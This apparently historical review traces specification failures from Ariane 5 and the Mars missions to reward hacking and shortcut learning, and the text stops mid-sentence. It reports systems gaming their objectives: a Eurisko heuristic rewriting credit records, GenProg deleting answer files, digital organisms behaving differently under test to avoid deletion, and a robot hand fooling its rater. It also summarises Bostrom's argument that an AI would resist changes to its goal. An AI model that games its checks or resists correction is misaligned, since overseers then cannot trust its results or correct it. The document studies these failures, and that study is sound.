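Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after liftoff the value passed the limit, the conversion failed and the inertial reference computer shut down. The designers had intended this shutdown, since they assumed any fault would be a random hardware failure and the reserve computer could take over. The reserve was running the same program with the same data, so it shut down too. The rocket's main computer then received a diagnostic bit pattern, processed it as flight data and turned the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off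 course, broke up and exploded.

Engineers had coded the conversion correctly for Ariane 4, and a proof of its correctness for that rocket would still have been valid on the morning of the Ariane 5 launch. But the trajectory had changed, much as conditions change for a trained system under distribution shift. The requirements for Ariane 5 did not include the new trajectory data. According to Leveson, the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the data out, and the accident report gives no reason. The omission made the fault harder to find in reviews and tests.

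Reusing the software was less careless than it looks in hindsight. Engineers often introduce errors when they change working code, especially other people's, and Leveson considers the project's reluctance to do so well founded as a general policy. But the software's good record on Ariane 4 showed only that it worked on flights like Ariane 4's. The precondition could have been written next to the conversion in one line, and an engineer could have checked it against the new trajectory in an afternoon.

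### What the counts measure

Leveson and Turner gave no figures for their remark about coding errors, but several researchers of the period counted causes.

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 387 errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning that they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. The safety-related errors most often came from gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed in order to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Errors without safety implications more commonly began in the design phase.

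Lutz traced each error in three steps, from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the process that allowed the mistake. At the first step, 52% of Voyager's safety-related errors and 47% of Galileo's were cases in which the software did not follow its functional requirements. An investigator who stopped there would call about half of them implementation errors. At the second step, the main reason for such faults was that the developers had not recognised or understood the requirements. Both descriptions are correct, so the share of errors attributed to requirements depends partly on how far back the investigator traces the causes.

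In a later study, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski found much smaller shares. They read 326 reports of anomalies from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers and 189 reports of the most critical anomalies on seven spacecraft in flight. New or misunderstood requirements played a part in 65 of the test reports (20%) and 25 of the flight reports (13%). Excluding cases in which the software was right and the people testing or operating it were confused leaves 38 test reports (12%) and 18 flight reports (10%). The two studies are compatible because the later one looked for four patterns of discovering a requirement late, and an error could have its roots in the requirements without fitting any of them.

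The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorted 34 incidents with industrial control systems by the phase of work in which the primary cause arose. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats this analysis unchanged from the first edition of 1995, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the breakdown. Inadequate specification was the primary cause in 15 of the incidents (44%). Changes after the system entered service accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for another 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

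O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes an inadequate specification for a low-pressure alarm on a fire-water supply. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm stayed silent. The alarm was built to detect low pressure, as its designers had specified, but they needed to know whether water was available.

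HSE had chosen its cases to illustrate preventable failures, so the percentages may not apply to control systems in general. HSE also assigned each incident only one primary cause, and people can disagree about which cause that is. Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, who were planning a successor to the HSE guide, remarked in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2002) that an engineer and a usability expert might validly assess the same incident differently. The Ariane 5 failure could be classed as inadequate specification, because the specification omitted the trajectory, or as a design and implementation error, because the conversion had no protection.

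MacKenzie (1994), in *Computer-related accidental death*, estimated that computer-related accidents had killed about 1,100 people worldwide up to the end of 1992. He attributed more than 90% of the deaths to problems in the interaction between people and computers. Software errors accounted for about 3%, nearly all from one event in 1991, when a rounding error that grew over time made a Patriot missile battery miss an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Because he counted deaths rather than errors or incidents, a single airliner crash can outweigh every software error in the data. MacKenzie considered his data inadequate and called for systematic collection. He also warned against taking comfort from a low figure, because people who believe computers are safe may stop taking the precautions that make them safer.

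NASA's later catalogue covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, reports that the software produced wrong output in 85% of cases and stopped in the rest. Missing code, a category that includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations, accounted for 40%. Ordinary programming mistakes accounted for 18%, a figure repeated in a NASA bulletin on the study (NASA, 2023). In the catalogue's table, 22 incidents involved missing code and 10 involved programming mistakes, with one in both groups. Many of the other 24 involved wrong data or a bad command from an operator.

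An incident counted as missing code if adding some code could have prevented it. The table lists both Therac-25 and Ariane 5 as programming mistakes with no missing code. But a check that the beam and the turntable agreed would have stopped the Tyler overdoses, and a routine to handle the overflow could have saved the rocket. Changing those two answers to yes raises the share of missing code from 40% to 44%. Prokop acknowledges that the judgement is subjective and easier to make in hindsight. Missing code also may not mean a missing requirement. In 2007 the computers of F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line, and Prokop doubts that anyone would sensibly have written a requirement about it. A realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the problem.

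These studies don't show how often programmers make mistakes, because they leave out the many errors that programmers correct before a spacecraft reaches system testing or a control system goes into service. Requirements errors are more likely to remain because the usual tests check the software against the same faulty requirements. Their large share among accidents is therefore partly a result of successful debugging. That share still matters to an investigator, who sees only the errors that were not caught.

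The cause given for the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 depends on who classified it. Software on the ground gave thruster data in English units where the navigation software needed metric ones, and the spacecraft flew too low into the Martian atmosphere. Leveson recounts that the official report seemed to blame the programmers and recommended training them to follow the interface specification. The journalist James Oberg wrote that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, had never specified the units. According to the developers, an earlier mission's software had contained the conversion factor of 4.45 in an equation without a comment, and they lost it when they replaced the equation for a new thruster. NASA's catalogue lists the accident as a data error, not as a programming mistake or missing code.

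### Parts that work and systems that fail

Leveson argues that most accidents involving software are system accidents, which arise from the way components interact, often when every component has done what its specification required. She distinguishes reliability, which means that a part performs its specified function, from safety, which depends on what that function does in a particular system. Software can therefore be reliable and still be unsafe.

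The Mars Polar Lander, lost a few months after the Climate Orbiter, is her clearest case, although investigators had to infer what happened because nobody recovered the spacecraft. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to switch off the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander could tip over. The sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not specifically mention it, so the programmers made no allowance for it. The software probably stored the false signal as a touchdown, then shut down the engines when it began using the sensor data at 40 metres, and the lander fell.

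The sensors behaved as the engineers expected, the software met its written requirements, and stopping the engines quickly was a sensible rule. Testing each against its own specification would have found nothing wrong. The requirements lacked information about how they interacted, which people on the project had access to. The accident report speculated that the programmers or a reviewer might have noticed the gap if the requirement had explained what it was guarding against. Leveson adds that specifications often describe what software should do in normal conditions but rarely what it must never do, such as stop the engines in mid-air. A later road-vehicle standard applies similar thinking to hazards that arise without any fault.

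This view also changes what counts as a precaution. A spare part protects well against wear, because two parts seldom wear out at the same moment, but not against a design error that both copies share, as happened with Ariane 5's two inertial computers. In 2004 Leveson developed these ideas into a general accident model called STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control. Designers state the constraints that the whole system has to respect, such as keeping the engines firing until the lander is on the ground. After an accident, investigators ask why neither the equipment nor the people around it enforced the constraint. The reason may lie in the code, in a budget, or in the failure to hold a meeting.

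Of the five losses Leveson examined, only Ariane 5 and the Polar Lander fit the description "every part worked" well. The Climate Orbiter's software violated its interface specification, according to its developers. A Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999. That failure began when an engineer entered a wrong constant, a simple slip like those on the Cambridge list of likely mistakes. Faulty changes to ground software and operators' mistakes together led to a temporary loss of contact with the SOHO solar observatory in 1998. All five projects also had overconfident managers or unclear responsibilities, but so do many projects that succeed. Without successful missions for comparison, the five cases cannot show how much these conditions raised the risk.

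The Titan accident shows how an ordinary slip can get as far as a launch. A wrong constant in a software filter set the measured roll rate to zero. The rocket did not need the filter, but engineers had kept it for consistency. Engineers at the launch site reported problems with the software to the contractor in Denver, where nobody seems to have taken them seriously. On launch day the software kept reporting zero rotation when it should have registered the Earth's, but nobody was responsible for checking that figure. The programme office had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing since 1994, and it regarded the software as mature and trouble-free.

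## 1983–2018: programs that meet the stated objective and miss the intended one

Accident investigators in the 1980s and 1990s found gaps in requirements by reading documents after something had gone wrong. Many such gaps do no harm for years because the conditions that would expose them don't arise, as with the unprotected number conversion on Ariane 4. An optimizing program is more likely to expose such gaps because it tries many behaviours, scores each against a stated objective and keeps the ones that score best. If breaking an unwritten rule raises the score, a long enough search will probably find a way to break it.

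Suppose one in a million possible behaviours exploits a gap in the objective, and these behaviours outscore all the others. A programmer who picks one behaviour without noticing the gap has about a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting it. A search that tries ten million behaviours at random and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 99.995% chance.

Designers can also find the gap between the stated and intended objectives by thinking carefully. Samuel saw in advance that his checkers program could satisfy its learning rule by counting squares, and he prevented it from doing so. But this requires anticipating the loophole, which designers often failed to do over the next few decades.

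### Eurisko's record of credit

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wanted a program that could make discoveries. His first attempt, AM, started from set theory and used heuristics (rules of thumb such as "look for extreme examples") to reach arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, most of its new ideas were worthless, because Lenat had written the heuristics for sets and they worked poorly on numbers. He let AM's successor, Eurisko, invent, test and alter its heuristics as well.

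Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stored each concept and heuristic as a unit with labelled slots. The Worth slot held a number for the unit's value, and the MyCreator slot held the name of the person or heuristic that had produced the unit. Lenat kept such records so the program could look for patterns, for instance in everything a new heuristic had tried to make.

Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that Lenat once noticed a new heuristic whose worth kept rising even though it did nothing useful. It looked for the new concepts with the highest worth and put its own name in their creator slots.

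One of Eurisko's heuristics raised its own score, which did not require a coding mistake. Lenat had deliberately let heuristics change one another, because that was how the program was supposed to improve, but they could also edit the record that determined credit for a discovery. Johnson lists the episode among the program's bugs and writes that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". The phrase suggests more planning than there was, since Eurisko generated variants of its rules and one happened to have this effect.

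The same kind of search produced Eurisko's best-known success. In 1981 Lenat entered a national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players design their own fleets. Most contestants brought about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships with enormous guns. After some 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko had arrived at 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Lenat won easily. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, he won again, and they told him they would end the tournaments if he won a third time. His fleets had broken no rule, but the organisers evidently wanted a different kind of contest from the one their hundreds of pages of rules defined.

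### Why the bicycle went in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a learning system that had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm say they first rewarded the system for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

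Suppose the bonus is 1 point for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal. The bicycle rides 20 metres towards the goal and then circles its starting point at a radius of 20 metres. On each lap, its distance from the goal grows from 980 to 1,020 metres, which loses no points, and then shrinks back to 980, which earns 40.

| Ride | Metres ridden | Points if only approach counts | Points if retreat costs the same |
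|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 25 laps, then to the goal | 4,142 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 laps, then to the goal | 13,566 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

A large prize for arriving doesn't help if there is no time limit and later points count as much as earlier ones, because one more lap before collecting the prize always adds 40 points.

The penalty for retreating also has to be the right size. At half a point per metre, each lap still gains 20 points. At two points per metre, laps lose points, but so do sensible detours. A rider who goes back 100 metres to get around a fence loses 200 points and regains only 100 by riding forward again.

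The bonus and the charge balance exactly in Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based form from 1999, $F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which repaired the corridor robot's reward. For the bicycle, the potential $\Phi$ can be minus the distance to the goal, so it rises from −1,000 at the start to 0 on arrival. To see why such a bonus is safe, add it up over a ride through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, discounting the bonus at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$:

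$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If $\gamma$ is less than 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero as the ride goes on. It is exactly zero if the ride ends at the goal. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is 1,000 points for the bicycle. Every policy that starts from the same place receives this amount, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best. Without discounting, as in the table, the theorem assumes that every policy eventually finishes the task.

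The same result holds for single decisions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward a learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. With the bonus, this value becomes

$$Q^*_{\text{bonus}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The bonus subtracts the same number from the value of every action available in a state, so the best action doesn't change. According to Klassen's slides, a similar identity holds for any policy, so a nearly best policy under the modified reward is also nearly best under the original one.

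Ng and colleagues used the theorem to explain some well-known "bugs" (their quotation marks) in reward shaping. A programmer who checked the bicycle's reward code against the stated reward would have found nothing to correct.

Standard algorithms keep an estimate of $Q$ for each action and revise it with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that giving the learner a potential-based bonus has the same effect as adding the potential to its initial estimates and giving no bonus. So the designer is giving the learner a first guess about which states are promising. A bad guess can slow training a lot, but it does not change which policy is best.

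*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that robotics researchers mostly kept to ordinary bonuses after the 1999 paper, so the claim in lecture slides from Brown University (2024) that everybody changed how they did shaping seems too strong. In its tests on a humanoid robot, potential-based bonuses sped up learning only slightly, though their exact size mattered much less than that of ordinary bonuses. The theorem also does not address whether the original reward is correct. If that reward is wrong, a potential-based bonus leaves the same wrong policy optimal.

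### Evolved creatures and repaired programs

Digital evolution is another way to search. A program creates a population of candidates, such as designs for a walking robot, and scores each one with a fitness function. It copies the high scorers with random changes and repeats this over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, about results that surprised researchers in the field.

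In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could travel over land. He scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, which was fast enough to score well. Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring it.

Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, which seemed to rule out towers. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air. Both measures were reasonable descriptions of jumping for creatures that actually jumped.

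The same thing can happen with software tests. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, and its fitness function is the number of tests a program passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. In Hoare's notation, the postcondition was "the output is in ascending order", which an empty list satisfies. The postcondition omitted the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. The people who wrote the tests had human programmers in mind, who would hardly need to be told this.

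In another experiment, GenProg's tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the tests then gave perfect scores to it and all its competitors. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used none.

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, and so avoided deletion.

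Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment, but speeds still rose. Organisms could copy faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during the test, and if it survived, it could copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment instead of in a separate test.

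Some objectives also left out constraints that experts took for granted. One evolutionary search designed a lens system that met the formal specification and was twice as good as the best published solutions, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why his algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and his team asked why their model had allowed it. After the model was patched, the search found another impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration. They knew that atoms do not occupy the same point but had left this out of the model, much as the Mars Polar Lander's requirements left out a false sensor signal that engineers knew about.

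Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection, so it cannot show how often such failures occur. But they think digital evolution is most likely to surprise its users through a mismatch between the fitness function and what the experimenter intended.

### A boat race without a finish

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the company wanted to measure how well reinforcement learning worked on racing games. CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

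The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. Benchmark results alone would have suggested that it raced better than humans, and someone had to watch the boat to find out that it was circling for targets instead of racing.

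Krakovna and colleagues present the targets as a badly designed shaping reward, like the bonus for the bicycle. But by OpenAI's account, the researchers used the game's own score as the objective, rather than adding the targets to a correct reward for finishing. A potential-based bonus would not have helped, because it would have preserved the advantage of circling in the lagoon.

Clark and Amodei suggested several ways to avoid writing the reward by hand. The agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its performance, and a small amount of such feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. They warned that each method could have faults. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where human ratings failed. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to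 grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, which fooled the person rating it.

### From nuisance to safety problem

Most researchers who encountered these failures patched the objective and carried on. Their experiments ran in simulation, where a falling creature or a burning boat wasted only their time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* what would happen if the optimizer were far more capable than its designers and acted in the real world. He used the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. If the goal is to make people smile, a superintelligent machine might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the programmers rule that out, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

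Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine might understand what its programmers had meant and still have no reason to do it. If its final goal is the one they wrote down, it will take their intention into account only when that helps it achieve the written goal. He also argued that such a machine would have reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a machine with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the present one. Krcah could write a new measure after seeing the towers, but Bostrom's programmers might have to get the objective right the first time, as Wiener had warned in 1960.

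The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had helped prove the shaping theorem, gave a simpler mathematical reason for concern in 2014. When a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a cleaning robot has 60 minutes and can work quickly or carefully. It cleans 1.01 square metres per minute when working quickly and 1 when working carefully, and it breaks things only when working quickly. If the objective counts only the area cleaned, the best plan is to work quickly for all 60 minutes. The robot then cleans just 0.6 square metres more than it would by working carefully throughout, and the objective puts no limit on the damage.

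Russell used the term "value alignment problem" for the task of giving machines objectives that match human values. He and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that a machine should treat the human's objective as unknown and learn about it from the human's behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because correction gives it more information about what the human wants.

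In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues brought these concerns closer to ordinary machine learning research. They thought that discussions of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative and that current systems already offered problems to experiment on. They described an accident as a case in which designers had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system they built produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where in the process things had gone wrong, and used an office-cleaning robot as their example.

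| Where things go wrong | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | The robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its vision |
| The objective is right, but checking it often is too expensive | Scalable oversight | The robot throws away somebody's phone because it cannot ask about every object |
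| The objective is right, but learning goes wrong | Unsafe exploration | The robot tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right, but learning goes wrong | Distribution shift | The robot uses on a factory floor what it learned in an office |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) includes implementation errors in its definition of accidents, but its five research problems concern objectives and learning, and none is devoted to ordinary coding errors.

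Amodei and colleagues also argued that wrong objectives have general causes, which make the right objective hard to choose. This answered a possible objection, close to the old default explanation, that cases of reward hacking have little in common and each merely shows that a designer was not competent enough. One cause of wrong objectives is that a robot can observe the world only through imperfect sensors, so a designer who wants a clean office may end up rewarding the absence of visible mess. Another is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. A robot that cleans well normally uses more bleach, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. A third is that a reward has to be computed on a physical device, which a sufficiently capable system could tamper with. Eurisko's heuristic had done something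 similar when it edited the record of credit.

General remedies turned out to be difficult as well. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for any difference between the room's present and original states. But the robot would then resist changes from every other source, including the people who work there. It might be better to compare the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

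*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned several of these problems into tests. Each test is a small simulated world with a reward function, which the agent learns from, and a separate performance function, which measures what the designers want and which the agent never sees. A world poses a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are the same. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the researchers had only the score that the agent was maximising. The method is harder to apply outside toy worlds, because designers who could write down a complete performance function would usually make it the reward.

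The taxonomy spread to neighbouring fields. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark paper. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applies the taxonomy's five problems to digital evolution and notes that side effects are often impossible there by design, since a simulated robot has nothing of value to break. This may help explain why the evolution anecdotes include many gamed measures but few harmful side effects.

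### Krakovna's list

Before 2018, researchers shared many of these failures as anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues blame the conventions of scientific papers, which usually report the final successful experiment as if it had been the only one. A researcher who found that a fitness function meant to reward jumping rewarded towers instead would fix it and publish the jumping results, so a newcomer reading the paper would not know that the first two measures had failed.

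Victoria Krakovna published a master list of such cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI* on April 2, 2018. She took them from several existing collections, put them in a common format and added a form through which anyone could submit more. She limited the list to behaviours that, as Kotaku quoted her, are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". According to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, press attention brought in new submissions. By 2020 the list had about 60 entries.

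The list did for these failures some of what Lutz's error studies and HSE's incident collection had done for requirements. When Sims's creatures fell over in 1994, it looked like a problem with one experiment. The list put that case alongside a boat in a lagoon, a deleted answer file and a circling bicycle, which made it recognizable as an instance of a known kind of failure. Researchers who got a suspiciously good result could look up what had happened to others. They could also look for what the cases had in common, which is difficult when each one is an anecdote known only within one laboratory.

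A common format with links to the original accounts also protects against errors in retelling. Broadview Press's *Case Study* (2025) on CoastRunners wrongly calls it an Atari game. The AI Incident Database classifies the case as "post-deployment", although OpenAI described an internal experiment.

Krakovna's list omits experiments in which nothing strange happened, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. It probably also overrepresents funny cases. But it does establish that the failure occurs with many different algorithms and tasks, and with experienced designers, which makes individual carelessness a less convincing explanation.

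### Are exploited bugs a separate problem?

Many entries on the list involve faulty simulators or games, and a sceptic can fairly call these coding errors. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The search almost immediately found near-perfect solutions, which made him suspicious. Some applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no force on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

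Feldt's search exceeded the limit because scores were highest there, unlike Ariane 5, which had exceeded a similar limit by chance the year before. Even so, the obvious fix for Feldt's simulator was to correct the calculation.

Lehman and colleagues list cases of programs exploiting bugs under a separate heading, "unintended debugging". A learning system also exploited a bug in the Atari game Q*bert. It found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without advancing to the next. The platforms blinked and the system kept gaining points, which raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

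The sceptic is right about part of the list. If all the code had done exactly what its programmers specified, the behaviour would have disappeared in the case of Feldt's brakes and almost certainly in Q*bert. It would have remained in the cases of Sims's falling creatures, the empty list and the boat, because the physics engine, the sorting test and the game were all working as intended.

Correct code would not be enough in general, either. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper, considers a designer who wants one reward but trains a system on another. It calls the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the training reward while lowering the one the designer wants. If every possible policy is available, including random mixtures of actions, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's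 expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The result doesn't mean that training will find such a change, and some pairs are safe when the set of policies is limited.

Krakovna and colleagues defend keeping the simulator cases on the list. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption that the system can exploit, rather than the bug itself. A designer who trains a robot in simulation assumes, usually without thinking about it, that the simulator's physics is right. The same problem can arise outside simulation, because plenty of real-world software is faulty. A designer who asks a system to optimise city traffic may assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. Amodei and colleagues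 make a similar point about an agent that discovers a memory error in its reward function. For the agent, they write, "this is not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

This argument explains why a search makes old bugs more important, but they are still bugs, and an investigator still has to find the faulty line and correct it. The correction gives less protection against a search, however. People played Q*bert for decades without coming across its bug, so fixing it would hardly have mattered to them. A system that tries millions of moves in search of points is much more likely to find that bug and, once somebody has fixed it, the next one.

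Feldt's experience led him to propose using evolution to test programs and discover what their requirements had left out. If a search is good at finding inputs that break a simulator, engineers can run one on purpose before they rely on the software. Later researchers counted Feldt's work among the beginnings of search-based software engineering.

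## 2012–2020: deployed learning systems fail without a faulty line of code

Most of the searches that exploited gaps in their objectives ran in laboratories. After a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, companies began putting learning systems into products that millions of people used. A neural network uses a large set of adjustable weights to turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output. In supervised learning, engineers supply examples with the right answers, called labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. The engineers then measure accuracy on a test set of examples they held back from training.

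Training a network to match labels is also a search for a high score, but the objective is simple and engineers usually code it correctly. Failures tend to come from the examples. If an irrelevant feature accompanies the right answer throughout the collection, the network can rely on it, and the test set won't reveal this because it normally comes from the same collection. A feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general is called a shortcut.

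### The network that learned the weather

Lecturers have long explained shortcuts with a story about tanks. In the usual version, researchers trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs for the US Army. It correctly classified all the photographs held back for testing, but did no better than chance on new ones from the Pentagon. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

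*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the tank story and concludes that it probably never happened. In a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the photos showed tanks in sunshine and empty woods under cloud. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said the difference was in how two rolls of film had been developed. People who tell the story also disagree about the decade, the army and how anyone noticed the mistake, and none of them cites a report by the people who did the work.

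Two recollections of the 1960s have better support. Laveen Kanal worked on a system at Philco-Ford in 1962–63 that recognised tanks in aerial photographs, and he recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, remembered hearing a talk in Los Angeles around that time about a tank-detecting network. After the talk, he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have tested his suggestion, and people who repeated it may have turned it into a finding. If the talk was about Kanal's project, Fredkin was probably wrong, because a 1962 report from that group describes a processing step that removes overall brightness.

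People kept telling the tank story because it illustrates a real problem quickly, and several of them admitted it might not be true. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists it as Incident 29, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, and the attached reports include the article that debunks it. A newer example has also been misreported. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from dogs, to see whether people could detect the flaw. A year later, a writer described the flaw as an accident.

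Real cases could replace the tank story. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol. They worked through one box at a time, and each box held one class. Bubbles in the alcohol formed different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Photographing the vials in random order would have prevented this.

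It can be hard to tell whether a feature is a shortcut. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with purple ink, and Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that the ink made a commercial network more likely to call a lesion malignant. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats the ink as a spurious feature, because a network that helps to make the diagnosis would be given photographs of lesions before anyone had marked them. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* raises the possibility that the ink is a legitimate clue, since it carries a doctor's opinion. Both can be right, because the answer depends on whether the clinic photographs the lesion before or after the doctor has looked at it, not on the network's code or weights.

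### Adversarial examples

In 2013 two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, published attacks that made trained classifiers fail by altering their inputs. Szegedy's group changed photographs too slightly for people to notice, but the network misclassified them. These altered photographs became known as adversarial examples, and they often fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data.

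Ian Goodfellow and colleagues later explained how such small changes can add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. It adds up the results and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.005 and lowers the others by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.0005 to the total, but together they add 5, which is enough to turn a clear "not cat" into a clear "cat". Deep networks are more complicated, but an attacker can work out how to adjust the pixels using the same calculation that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights.

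Many researchers thought adversarial examples were aberrations caused by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions or by chance patterns in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the networks were using real information that people do not notice. They used "bugs" to mean such aberrations, not coding mistakes.

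Their definitions make the idea precise. Let the label $y$ be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let a feature $f$ be any function that turns an image $x$ into a number. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to the image:

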